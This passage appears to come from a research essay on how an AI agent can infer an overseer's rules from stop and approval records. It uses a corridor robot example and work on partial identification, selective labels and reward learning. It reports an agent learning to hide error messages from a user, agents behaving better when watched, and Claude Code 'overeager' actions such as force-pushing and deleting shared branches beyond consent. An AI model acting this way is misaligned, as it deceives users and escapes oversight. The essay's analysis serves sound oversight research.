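provided that $\alpha + \beta < 1$, which means that a run with a violation is more likely to be stopped than one without.

Suppose the overseer stops 15% of runs, and we know only that the error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are at most 0.1 and 0.5. Since $p$ falls as $\alpha$ rises and rises with $\beta$, it is lowest when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, and highest when $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

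| False-stop rate $\alpha$ | Miss rate $\beta$ | Share of runs with a violation $p$ | Share of stops that followed a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.056 | 37% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 42% |

The share of runs with a violation could therefore be anywhere from 0.056 to 0.30. More runs would make the estimate of $s$ more precise but would barely change this range. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error in $s$ is below one percentage point, but the range for $p$ is still 24 points wide.

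The lower bound drops to zero when the false-stop rate could be as high as the stop rate. This happens at the interruption rates seen in Claude Code. If we treat turns as runs and keep the same limits on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a stop rate of 5% gives a $p$ between 0 and 0.10, and a stop rate of 9% gives one between 0 and 0.18. The rise in interruptions is therefore compatible with no change in how often the agent breaks a rule, or with no broken rules.

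### With no assumptions about the overseer

Without any limits on the errors, even very lopsided records are uninformative. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved the underlying result for rewards. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which encodes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes every bias and lapse. A pair $(p, R)$ fits a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function can be made to fit any policy $\pi$ by pairing it with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.

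The observer in this setup already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing more behaviour could not help. An agent also has no safe policy, because for any policy there is some reward under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The result also applies to stops, with the forbidden region in place of the reward and the overseer model in place of the planner. For any region and any pattern of stops, we can conceive of an overseer who presses the button in exactly that pattern for reasons unrelated to the region. If we allow every overseer model, the identified set for the corridors contains all 64 regions, including those that forbid A and B.

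Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation favours the wrong pairs of planner and reward. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and some of the simplest pairs are degenerate. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that just follows the policy. Another combines a reward for doing whatever the policy does with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. For stops, the counterparts would be an overseer who forbids nothing and presses the button out of habit, and an overseer who forbids exactly the states where the presses occur.

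Simplicity misleads only if the pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, so this part of the argument is weaker than the rest. They point out that human biases are intricate, that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from biases. But human behaviour is also intricate, and a complicated account of someone's wants and biases might still be the shortest way to generate it.

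Another of their results does not depend on that conjecture. If $(p, R)$ fits, so does the pair in which the person wants the exact opposite and reliably plans against those wants. The two programs differ by little more than two minus signs, so simplicity cannot be used to choose between them. The equivalent for stops is an overseer who halts every run that obeys the rule and allows every violation. For this overseer $\alpha = \beta = 1$, so the formula gives a violation rate of 85% when the stop rate is 15%.

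The record alone does not rule out the contrary overseer, implausible as such a person is. We rule them out by assuming that $\alpha + \beta < 1$. This is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that we cannot get from observation. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want even though a biased and an unbiased person can act alike.

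### Overseers who see only part of what happens

Some overseers are reasonable but see only part of what happens. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs and the system learns a reward from their choices. In the paper's model, the person sees only an observation of each trajectory, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief.

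In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs two pieces of software on a user's computer, and the user sees only a log. The agent can run the second installation with an instruction that hides error messages. If that installation fails with the errors hidden, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried it. A user who assumes the agent never tried will rate the hidden failure above a visible one, and a system that learns from these ratings without accounting for what the user couldn't see will learn to hide errors.

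Knowing exactly how the user forms beliefs helps, but may not be enough to determine the true values. Let the vector $G$ list the true value of each trajectory, and let $B$ be the matrix of the user's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. The feedback depends on $G$ only through $BG$, so adding any $G'$ with $BG' = 0$ to $G$ leaves the feedback unchanged. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines $G$ up to a constant and a $G'$ of this kind that rewards on individual states could produce. They call the set of such $G'$ the ambiguity.

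In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The user's feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the user thinks each one is. A reward function that assigns a high value to success with suppressed errors, and a low enough value to ordinary success to keep the average the same, fits the feedback equally well.

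The same problem can arise with stops. Suppose corridors D and E look identical on the overseer's camera. Whenever that view appears, the overseer thinks each corridor equally likely, and presses the button promptly if the chance of a violation is at least one half. The stops are then the same on every route whether the forbidden region is {D}, {E} or {D, E}. Sending the robot into E would help if E were merely unexplored, but here it adds no information, because the overseer stops the robot there in all three cases. The overseer might stop the robot in D only for fear that it is in E.

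Modelling the overseer's limited view is still worthwhile. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of their software examples with a simulated user. A learner that assumed the user saw everything never reached the best policy, while one that knew the user's beliefs reached it in three of the four versions. In one of those three, some ambiguity should in theory have remained, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

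Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security hole. In one example, a reviewer scores four pieces of code and overlooks the only security hole among them. The scores therefore reveal nothing about how the reviewer feels about security holes, and they fit even a reward that favours such holes. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a security hole the reviewer notices, removes the ambiguity. The reviewer still overlooks the first hole, but the learner takes this into account when interpreting that score.

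An overseer who misses some hazards could similarly reveal a rule by catching other hazards of the same kind, if the agent knows which ones the overseer can see. But the two theories use graded information. Lang and Forré assume numerical scores, and Lang and colleagues assume that the learner knows how often the person would choose each option. A stop shows only that the overseer's concern crossed some threshold, so it will usually leave more uncertainty about the rule.

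### How much do modest assumptions restore?

Armstrong and Mindermann did not think their result was a reason for despair, and hoped that minimal assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient. The best support for this comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They asked how wrong an inferred reward can be if the assumed model of the person is slightly wrong. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and let $\pi^*$ be the person's real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed behaviour. Their bound is

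$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*))\big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The bound requires the log of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, and $c$ measures how strongly concave it is. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again.

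Hong and colleagues prove that, without this condition, a learner can infer a badly wrong reward even when the person differs from its model by an arbitrarily small amount. Their proof relies on a contrived case in which the person's behaviour is altered at exactly the actions in the data. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-lander game, using both simulated biases and demonstrations from ten people, the inferred reward improved steadily as the model got closer to the person's real behaviour.

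However, the bound does not apply to explanations that predict the same observations. Hong and colleagues explicitly assume that the data single out one reward, and they name this as a limitation. Their concavity condition also rules out different rewards that predict the same behavior. If two different rewards gave every action the same probability, the condition would make every action more probable under a reward halfway between them, which is impossible because probabilities that add up to one cannot all increase.

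Lang and colleagues have a similar guarantee that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values when the ambiguity is zero. In both cases, a roughly correct model is good enough if the exact model would have given a unique answer.

The kind of human error a model assumes also matters. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that assuming the wrong type of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself. One of their simulated people is short-sighted and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is out of view. A learner that assumes the person is far-sighted but slightly noisy concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. By the same logic, an overseer who always stops the agent one step late does little harm to inference if the agent knows about the delay.

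We can test the reply for stops by counting the regions that fit the corridor record under different assumptions. Suppose the robot repeats its two routes indefinitely, run 1 always finishes, and run 2 always ends at D. Except in the first and last rows, the overseer is either always prompt or always one step late.

| Assumption about the overseer | Regions that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Stops only for violations, but may overlook any of them | 48 |
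| Stops every violation, but may also stop for other reasons | 16 |
| In each corridor, misses at most half of violations and makes false stops on at most a tenth of permitted visits | 12 |
| Stops every violation and nothing else | 12 |
| Stops every violation and nothing else, always promptly | 4 |

The fourth row supports the reply. Even if the overseer may miss half of all violations, after enough runs these loose limits support the same conclusions as assuming no errors at all. If A were forbidden, the overseer would stop the robot there, or one step later, at least half the time, so a long series of finished runs shows that A is allowed. If C and D were both allowed, the overseer would stop at most a tenth of the runs at D, so stopping all of them shows that at least one is forbidden. The limits can also be refuted. If an overseer who stops the robot without delay did so on 30% of visits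 to a corridor, that rate would be too high for an allowed corridor and too low for a forbidden one.

But these limits have to hold in each corridor separately, and an agent's designers are more likely to know an overall error rate. Suppose that the robot takes the second route in one run out of twenty, and that the impatient overseer stops it on the carpet every time. Then only 5% of all runs end in a false stop, well under a limit of 10%, but every visit to D ends in one. The evidence from Claude Code and the robot arm suggests that false stops do cluster in places where the agent is slow or stuck. If so, any fixed feature of a place that slows the agent down will look like a rule against going there, and an overall limit on false stops will rule out none of the 16 regions.

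## What does it show when the overseer does not stop the agent?

Corridors A and B counted as surely allowed because the overseer let run 1 finish. That inference assumed that the overseer watches every run and stops every violation. Without that assumption, there are at least three possible reasons why the overseer did not stop a run. The overseer may have had no objection, may have been looking elsewhere, or may have been watching a camera that did not show the violation.

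Only the first of these amounts to permission, but the record can look the same in all three cases. Statisticians would call this a missing-data problem. Each run either broke the overseer's rule or did not, but the record shows which only if the overseer would have stopped the agent for a violation. Researchers developed the methods below for surveys, epidemics, courts and banks, so applying them to stops is again an extension that depends on the assumptions stated at each step.

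### Actions that break the rule only sometimes

So far each corridor has been either forbidden or allowed, but many rules depend on circumstances missing from the robot's log. An overseer might let the robot use corridor B except when the floor is wet. If the log shows the corridor but not whether the floor was wet, two identical entries for B can describe one permitted run and one violation.

To write this down, we can split each state into a part $x$ that the log records and a part $u$ that it omits. The rule is as definite as before, since $(x,u)$ is either in the forbidden region $R$ or not. But the log only distinguishes values of $x$, so the most it could reveal about B is the violating share,

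$$v(x) = P\big((x,u) \in R \mid x\big).$$

If the log covers everything the rule depends on, $v(x)$ is 0 or 1, and a single watched run without a stop shows that $x$ is allowed. Otherwise $v(x)$ can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In that case, even many runs through B without a stop don't show that the next one is allowed, because the floor may be wet.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses "intangibles" for unrecorded factors that a human decision-maker takes into account. Most overseers probably rely on some, so we should expect violating shares between 0 and 1 even when the overseer applies a strict rule perfectly.

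### Bounds from 100 runs

Suppose the robot has driven through B 100 times. The overseer watched 40 of these runs and stopped 6 of them, and the log shows which runs the overseer watched. Assume for now that the overseer stops every violation in a watched run and stops for no other reason.

Let $V$ mean that a run contains a violation and $W$ that the overseer watched it. The law of total probability splits the violating share into a watched part and an unwatched part:

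$$P(V) = P(V \mid W)\,P(W) + P(V \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W).$$

The record supplies three of the four quantities on the right. The overseer watched 40% of runs, so $P(W) = 0.4$ and $P(\text{not } W) = 0.6$. The overseer stopped 6 of the 40 watched runs, so $P(V \mid W) = 0.15$. The first product is therefore $0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.06$, which is the overall stop rate.

The fourth quantity, $P(V \mid \text{not } W)$, is the violating share among unwatched runs, and nothing in the record bears on it. If none of those runs broke the rule, the total is 0.06. If all of them did, it is $0.06 + 0.6 = 0.66$. In general,

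$$P(\text{stop}) \;\le\; P(V) \;\le\; P(\text{stop}) + P(\text{unwatched}).$$

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives this bound for any event whose outcome is sometimes missing. Tightening it requires further assumptions, because each value inside it would result from some pattern of violations in the unwatched runs. The width of the bound equals the share of runs that nobody watched.

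More runs of the same kind would not narrow these bounds. If the robot made 10,000 runs, and the overseer watched 4,000 and stopped 600, the bounds would still be 0.06 and 0.66. The larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the stop rate among watched runs, which is 0.15. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.07 to 0.29 with 40 watched runs, and about 0.14 to 0.16 with 4,000.

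A run should count as watched only if the overseer would have noticed a violation. If the camera failed to show the floor in 10 of the 34 quiet watched runs, those 10 count as unwatched, and the upper bound rises to 0.76.

The only violating share that the record identifies, 0.15, describes watched runs, but a robot about to make an unsupervised run needs information about unwatched ones. Reporting only 0.15 would be similar to a habit that Manski (2025) criticises among economists in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*. When they cannot credibly estimate the quantity a decision depends on, they estimate a different one that they can.

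### What each further assumption buys

The table adds assumptions about the unwatched runs, first for the ideal overseer and then for one who makes mistakes. As before, the second overseer has a false-stop rate of at most 0.1 and a miss rate of at most 0.5.

| Assumption about unwatched runs | Overseer makes no errors | Overseer makes errors within the limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 to 0.66 | 0.02 to 0.72 |
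| They violate no more often than watched runs | 0.06 to 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| They violate exactly as often as watched runs | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.30 |

At first, the overseer's errors matter less than the unwatched runs. For a stop rate of 15%, the earlier calculation gave a violating share between 0.056 and 0.30, which here applies only to the watched runs. These are 40% of all runs, so they contribute between 0.02 and 0.12 to the overall violating share. The unwatched runs add anything from 0 to 0.6, so the overall share lies between 0.02 and 0.72. Unwatched runs account for 0.60 of that range's width, and the overseer's errors account for the other 0.10.

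The bottom row follows from the assumption of random watching. That assumption is credible if a lottery picks the runs to watch, the overseer keeps to the schedule, and the robot behaves the same whether or not anyone is there. It isn't enough that nobody chose the runs deliberately. For example, if the overseer watches during office hours and the cleaners mop at night, most runs on wet floors will go unwatched.

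Manski notes that no data can refute an assumption about the missing outcomes alone, because those outcomes are not observed. The record therefore can never expose a mistaken assumption about whether the unstopped runs broke the rule. It can provide evidence against an assumption about all runs, stopped and unstopped together. If the designers had asserted that at most 5% of runs break the rule, six stops in 100 runs would count against that claim, and 600 in 10,000 would be decisive.

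The assumption in the middle row is weaker. It holds if the overseer tends to check when something seems risky, for example when an alarm sounds or the robot is nearing a known hazard. It fails if the overseer's attention lapses when the rule matters most, or if the agent has learned to behave better when observed.

#### The same problem in an epidemic

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used the same kind of assumption early in the pandemic, when health authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or known contact with an infected person. Being tested corresponds to being watched, and testing positive corresponds to being stopped. By 6 April 2020, laboratories had tested about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy. Without an assumption about untested people, the bounds on the infection rate were more than 98 percentage points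 wide in all three places.

Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have had the virus than tested people, which the testing criteria made plausible. They also assumed that positive results were always right and that between 10% and 40% of people with negative results were infected.

| Place | Bounds on the share infected by 6 April 2020 |
|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.001 to 0.517 |
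| New York | 0.008 to 0.645 |
| Italy | 0.003 to 0.510 |

These ranges are still wide, mainly because some negative test results may be false. The assumption caps the infection rate among the untested at the rate among the tested, so any uncertainty about the tested group carries over to nearly the whole population. The same is true of the corridor bounds. In the middle row of the table, the upper bound is 0.15 for an ideal overseer and 0.30 for one who may miss violations. An overseer who watches only a few runs therefore needs to detect violations in them reliably.

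The widely quoted fatality rate for Italy was 12.5%, but this was the rate among people with confirmed infections. The bounds still showed that the rate among everyone infected could be at most 8.6%.

#### Limiting the difference instead of ruling it out

Designers may suspect that watched and unwatched runs differ, but not wildly. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, get bounds by limiting how far the two groups can differ. For the ideal overseer, suppose the violating share of unwatched runs is within $\delta$ of the 0.15 found in watched runs, where $\delta$ is at most 0.15. The violating share of all runs is then between $0.15 - 0.6\delta$ and $0.15 + 0.6\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the range is 0.12 to 0.18.

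The same calculation can give the highest violation rate that is tolerable in unwatched runs. If the designers can tolerate a violating share of 0.20 across all runs, the unwatched runs may violate at a rate of up to $(0.20 - 0.06)/0.6$, or about 0.23. The robot is therefore within tolerance unless the violation rate is more than about eight percentage points higher in unwatched runs than in watched ones. People who know the building can judge whether a gap that large is likely, which is easier than guessing the rate itself.

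Rambachan and colleagues call this a breakdown level and calculate one for personal loans at a large Australian bank. A standard analysis suggests that a credit score is more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They work out how much applicants without loan outcomes would have to differ from those with outcomes for that gap to disappear.

A total known from another source can also reveal how many cases went unobserved. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses this method for breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51% had a mammogram over ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed. Published statistics put the rate for the whole group at about 2%, which implies a rate of roughly 1% among the women without a mammogram. In the corridor, if wheel marks on wet floors show that 10 of the 100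 runs broke the rule, four of those must have been among the 60 unwatched runs, though the marks may not show which four.

### If nobody records the watching

Most logs of agent behaviour record which runs the overseer stopped, but not which runs the overseer watched. With 6 stops in 100 runs, the overseer may have watched every run or only the six that ended in a stop. The upper bound on the violating share rises from 0.66 to 1, because the other 94 runs could all be violations that nobody watched. Assuming that the overseer watched runs at random no longer gives an estimate either, because the violating share is then 0.06 divided by the share of runs watched, which is unknown.

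Knowing roughly how often the overseer was watching recovers much of this. If a timesheet shows that the overseer was at the desk for 40% of the runs, without saying which, the bounds return to 0.06 and 0.66, and assuming random watching again gives 0.15. To draw conclusions about each corridor, though, the robot would need to know the share of runs watched there.

Machine-learning researchers study this situation as positive-unlabelled learning, in which some positive cases carry a label and the rest sit unmarked among the negatives. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* describes the version where the chance of a label depends on the case. Whether a sick person sees a doctor, for instance, depends on how bad the symptoms are and on whether the person can afford it. The chance that a positive case with features $x$ gets a label is its propensity score, $e(x)$.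 For an overseer who makes no false stops, $e(x)$ is the chance that a violation brings a stop, and

$$P(\text{stop} \mid x) = v(x)\,e(x).$$

The record shows only the product of how often the robot breaks the rule and how often the overseer is watching. A stop rate of 2% could come from a robot that rarely breaks the rule under an overseer who always watches, or from one that breaks it on every run under an overseer who almost never watches.

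### Selective labels in bail and lending

Courts and banks have a version of this problem in which the human decision itself determines which outcomes can be observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named it in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can miss the court date. Past cases used to train or test a predictive model therefore include outcomes only for defendants whom judges released.

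*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examines 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. A model trained on these data without correction would learn that the defendants judges worried about most were the most likely to appear in court. An agent makes a similar mistake if it records an unwatched run as "no stop" and learns that the run was safe.

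Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling such cases, and three of them have direct counterparts in the corridor:

| How to treat the missing outcomes | In the bail data | In corridor B | Violating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label | Detained people would have appeared | Unwatched runs were all fine | 0.06 |
| Assume the worst | Detained people would have failed to appear | Unwatched runs all broke the rule | 0.66 |
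| Drop the cases | Use released defendants only | Use watched runs only | 0.15 |

The first two are the worst-case bounds, which Steging and Zbiegień suggest using to test how much the missing outcomes matter. In their experiments, the choice among the five methods changed the predictions more than the choice among three types of model. One method gave extra weight to released defendants who resembled detained ones, which should correct for the judges' selection if the data contain everything the judges considered. Its predictions hardly differed from those of the method that dropped the detained defendants.

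In bail decisions, detaining a defendant hides the outcome, whereas stopping an agent reveals a violation and hides only what would have come next. Releasing a defendant therefore corresponds to watching a run.

#### The gap depends on the plan

A second idea that carries over comes from D'Amour's example of a microlending company that he advised as a graduate student. The company wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. Repayment data showed who was right when the officers had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there was no such data when the officers had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, because no loan was made. The uncertainty in the comparison is proportional to the share of applications in this second group, according to bounds that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) derive in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and D'Amour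 simplifies.

The width of the bounds therefore depends on what the agent plans to do next. Suppose the 40 watched runs through B were all by day and the 60 unwatched ones all by night. If the robot drives only by day, the violating share of its planned runs is 0.15, apart from sampling error. If it drives only by night, the share could be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds of 0.06 and 0.66 apply if it keeps the same mix of day and night runs.

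The agent's own choices can also determine what the overseer sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) extends the bail and lending problem to this case by studying a decision-maker whose published model determines which outcomes it observes. A robot that moves its runs to the night shift, where it has never been stopped, would similarly prevent itself from seeing the evidence that the move was a mistake.

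#### Conclusions that hold however the gaps are filled

Some comparisons have the same result whatever happened in the unwatched runs. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows this for algorithms judged on their accuracy for two groups and on their fairness between them. The best achievable results form a frontier, where an algorithm can improve in one respect only by doing worse in another. When outcomes are missing, both the frontier and the current algorithm's position are uncertain.

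The test fills in every missing outcome with the current algorithm's decision, so the algorithm makes no errors on those cases, which is the hardest case for any alternative. If the current algorithm still falls short of the frontier, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair, however the missing outcomes turn out. The result covers yes-or-no outcomes, with accuracy measured by the error rate and fairness by how equally the algorithm treats the two groups in its decisions. If the outcomes are missing at random given the recorded features, and every kind of case has some chance of being observed, the frontier is point identified.

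The filling-in step also works for stops, in a simpler form without the groups. Suppose the robot has entered a corridor 10 times and currently treats it as allowed. The overseer watched 8 of these runs and stopped 7. Even on the assumption most favourable to the current policy, that both unwatched runs were fine, treating the corridor as allowed is wrong for 7 of the 10 runs, while treating it as forbidden is wrong for only 3. If both unwatched runs were violations, the counts are 9 and 1. So the robot should switch to treating the corridor as forbidden, whatever happened in the unwatched runs.

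Corridor B gives no such answer. If all 60 unwatched runs were fine, treating B as allowed is wrong 6 times in 100 and treating it as forbidden is wrong 94 times. If they were all violations, the counts are 66 and 34. (These comparisons count a wrongly permitted run and a wrongly forbidden one as equally bad, which few overseers would.)

### When the overseer says yes

An explicit approval ought to be better evidence of permission than a missing stop, because the person has to do something to give it. Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and that the constant clicking leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

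Approvals therefore have the same gap as stops, because the log records the click but not whether anyone read the request. Suppose users refuse every action that they read about and object to, and refuse nothing else. The share of actions they would object to if they read every request is then at least the 7% they refused, and at most that 7% plus the unknown share they accepted unread. When users let the agent act without asking, as experienced users do more often, there is no click to record.

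Interviews and user reports suggest that unread approvals are common, but they don't establish how common. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described no longer reviewing the information in approval requests because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. An agent that took each approval as a reason to act more boldly could therefore be mistaking the user's fatigue for consent.

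*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Even an attentive user could not see the violation from such a request, just as the overseer whose camera does not show the floor could not see one there.

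#### A classifier that reads consent

In Anthropic's auto mode, an AI classifier handles approvals, using the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions to decide whether to block each action. Anthropic's tests of the classifier provide a rare measurement of how well a system can infer permission from what a person has said and done. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

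In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action would delete something or overwrite shared history, but misjudged whether the user's consent covered it. For example, a user had said to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of the code. In other cases the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic calls such instructions and approvals "approval-shaped evidence". It has tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

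With 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from about 9% to 30%. The test set also has a selective-labels problem, because it comes from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier's miss rate on those could be higher or lower.

What the record omits helps explain the misses. Whether a deletion is acceptable may depend on who else uses the files, which the earlier approval did not mention. In one incident behind the design of auto mode, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies. Like one watched run through corridor B on a dry floor, an approval of one deletion shows that the overseer accepted that action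 in those circumstances. It covers the next deletion only if nothing that matters to the rule has changed.

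## When does the unresolved part of the constraint matter?

Suppose the robot's only job is to carry parcels to a storeroom. The route through A and B takes ten minutes, and every other route takes longer. Under the ideal overseer, 12 possible forbidden regions fit the robot's record, and the best permitted route is the same whichever one is correct. The robot doesn't need to know whether C, D, E or F is forbidden to do this job.

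That can change even if the overseer's rule and the record stay the same. The table lists some changes to the building or the robot, made one at a time, and gives the number of regions in which each route is the fastest permitted one.

| What changes | Fastest permitted route |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A and B in all 12 regions |
| A new passage makes the route through C and D take four minutes | A and B in all 12 |
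| A new door out of C makes a route through A and C take seven minutes | A and C in 4, A and B in 8 |
| A new arm lets the robot open the door between E and F, a six-minute route | E and F in 3, A and B in 9 |

The new passage makes no difference because every region forbids C or D, so the shortcut is forbidden whichever region is correct. The new door does make a difference, because the robot may waste three minutes a trip if it keeps to A and B, and may break the rule if it goes through C. In the last row, the robot has become more capable and can now use corridors it has no information about. A better planner would have the same effect if the old one had never found the route.

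The robot only has to check the smallest of the 12 regions that fit, {C} and {D}. Forbidding more corridors can only remove routes, so a larger region never has a faster permitted route than a smaller one inside it. If neither {C} nor {D} permits a route faster than the best one through corridors that are certainly allowed, no other region does. The answer also depends on the overseer model. If the overseer might have halted run 2 out of impatience, the smallest region that fits is the empty one, and the four-minute shortcut through C and D may be open.

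### Comparing the data with the use

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general version of this comparison for rewards. They treat a source of data as a function $f$ that takes the true reward and returns everything an observer could learn from unlimited data of that kind. A use is a function $g$ that takes a reward and returns whatever the observer wants from it, such as the best policy. The use tolerates the ambiguity in the data if, for all rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

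$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

This is Dufour and Hsiao's condition for an identifiable function, applied to rewards. By the same relation, one data source is more informative than another if it separates every pair of rewards that the other separates, and some additional pairs.

To apply the test, Skalse and colleagues list the transformations of the reward that leave each function's output unchanged. One such output is the behaviour of an expert who makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a standard formula. The transformations that leave this behaviour unchanged are potential shaping and one other. Neither changes the best policy, so the infinitely many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour all share the same best policy.

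Most of the data sources in the paper pass this test if the environment stays fixed. Comparisons by a person who never makes an error can fail it, because they show which of two behaviours is better but not by how much, and an agent needs to know how much when outcomes depend on chance. Comparisons with errors can be more informative, because the person errs more often when the options are close, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap.

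#### When the environment changes

The unresolved part matters much more if the agent learns in one environment and acts in another. Suppose that on a dry floor, a fast turn keeps the robot in its lane half the time and makes it slide the other half. The reward can depend on which of these happens, but the expert's behaviour depends only on the average, which we can take to be zero. Rewards of 0 for staying in lane and 0 for sliding would fit, and so would 10 and −10, or −10 and 10. On a wet floor where the robot slides nine times out of ten, the three averages become 0, −8 and 8. We cannot even tell from the dry-floor data whether a fast turn on the wet floor is good or bad.

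Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for any data source that depends on the reward only through such averages. Wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, for any average value, some reward fits all the old data and gives the action that value. The theorem requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, and this particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

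Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that observing behaviour in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. They also distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward. Someone who only wants to imitate an expert can use a reward the expert does not hold, as long as it helps the imitation, but someone who wants to know what the expert is trying to achieve needs the expert's own reward. An agent that has to report the overseer's rule to a colleague, or follow it in a building nobody has described yet, is in the second position. Skalse and Abate leave environments with constraints to future work, so the next step extends their results.

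### From rewards to forbidden regions

The test still applies, because the unknown does not have to be a reward. Here $f$ takes an explanation (a forbidden region together with an overseer model) and returns the probability of each possible record, while $g$ returns the best permitted plan. Two general results also still apply. Anything computed from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source. And if each of two sources separates some cases that the other does not, together they leave less ambiguity than either alone.

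The test has to hold whatever the truth is, but an agent with a particular record only needs it to hold among the regions that fit that record. Those regions don't need to have all the same best choices, only one in common. If the route through E and F also took ten minutes, it would tie for best in three regions and be off limits in the other nine, but the route through A and B would be a best choice in all twelve.

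The list of transformations does not apply to a region, because potential shaping adds amounts to a reward and a region's labels can only be 0 or 1.

The result about changed environments needs a new argument, and the answer depends on what the overseer objects to. If the rule is about the corridors themselves, the labels still hold when the wheels or floor change. A and B remain surely allowed, and the new dynamics matter only because they change which corridors the robot would like to enter or cannot avoid entering. If the overseer objects to an action because of where it leads, a problem like the one with the fast turn comes up again. In Qadri and colleagues' forest driving example, it made no difference for the same car whether the rule covered only the trees or the whole set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. But a car with better brakes would be needlessly cautious if it still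 avoided the whole of the old set, and a car with worse brakes could stay outside that set and still hit a tree.

Forbidden regions, like error-free comparisons, also don't show how bad an outcome is. This doesn't matter if the robot can be certain of staying out of the region. But if every route has some chance of a skid into C or D, the best route depends on how bad C and D each are, which a yes-or-no rule doesn't specify.

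### Policies that are never stopped

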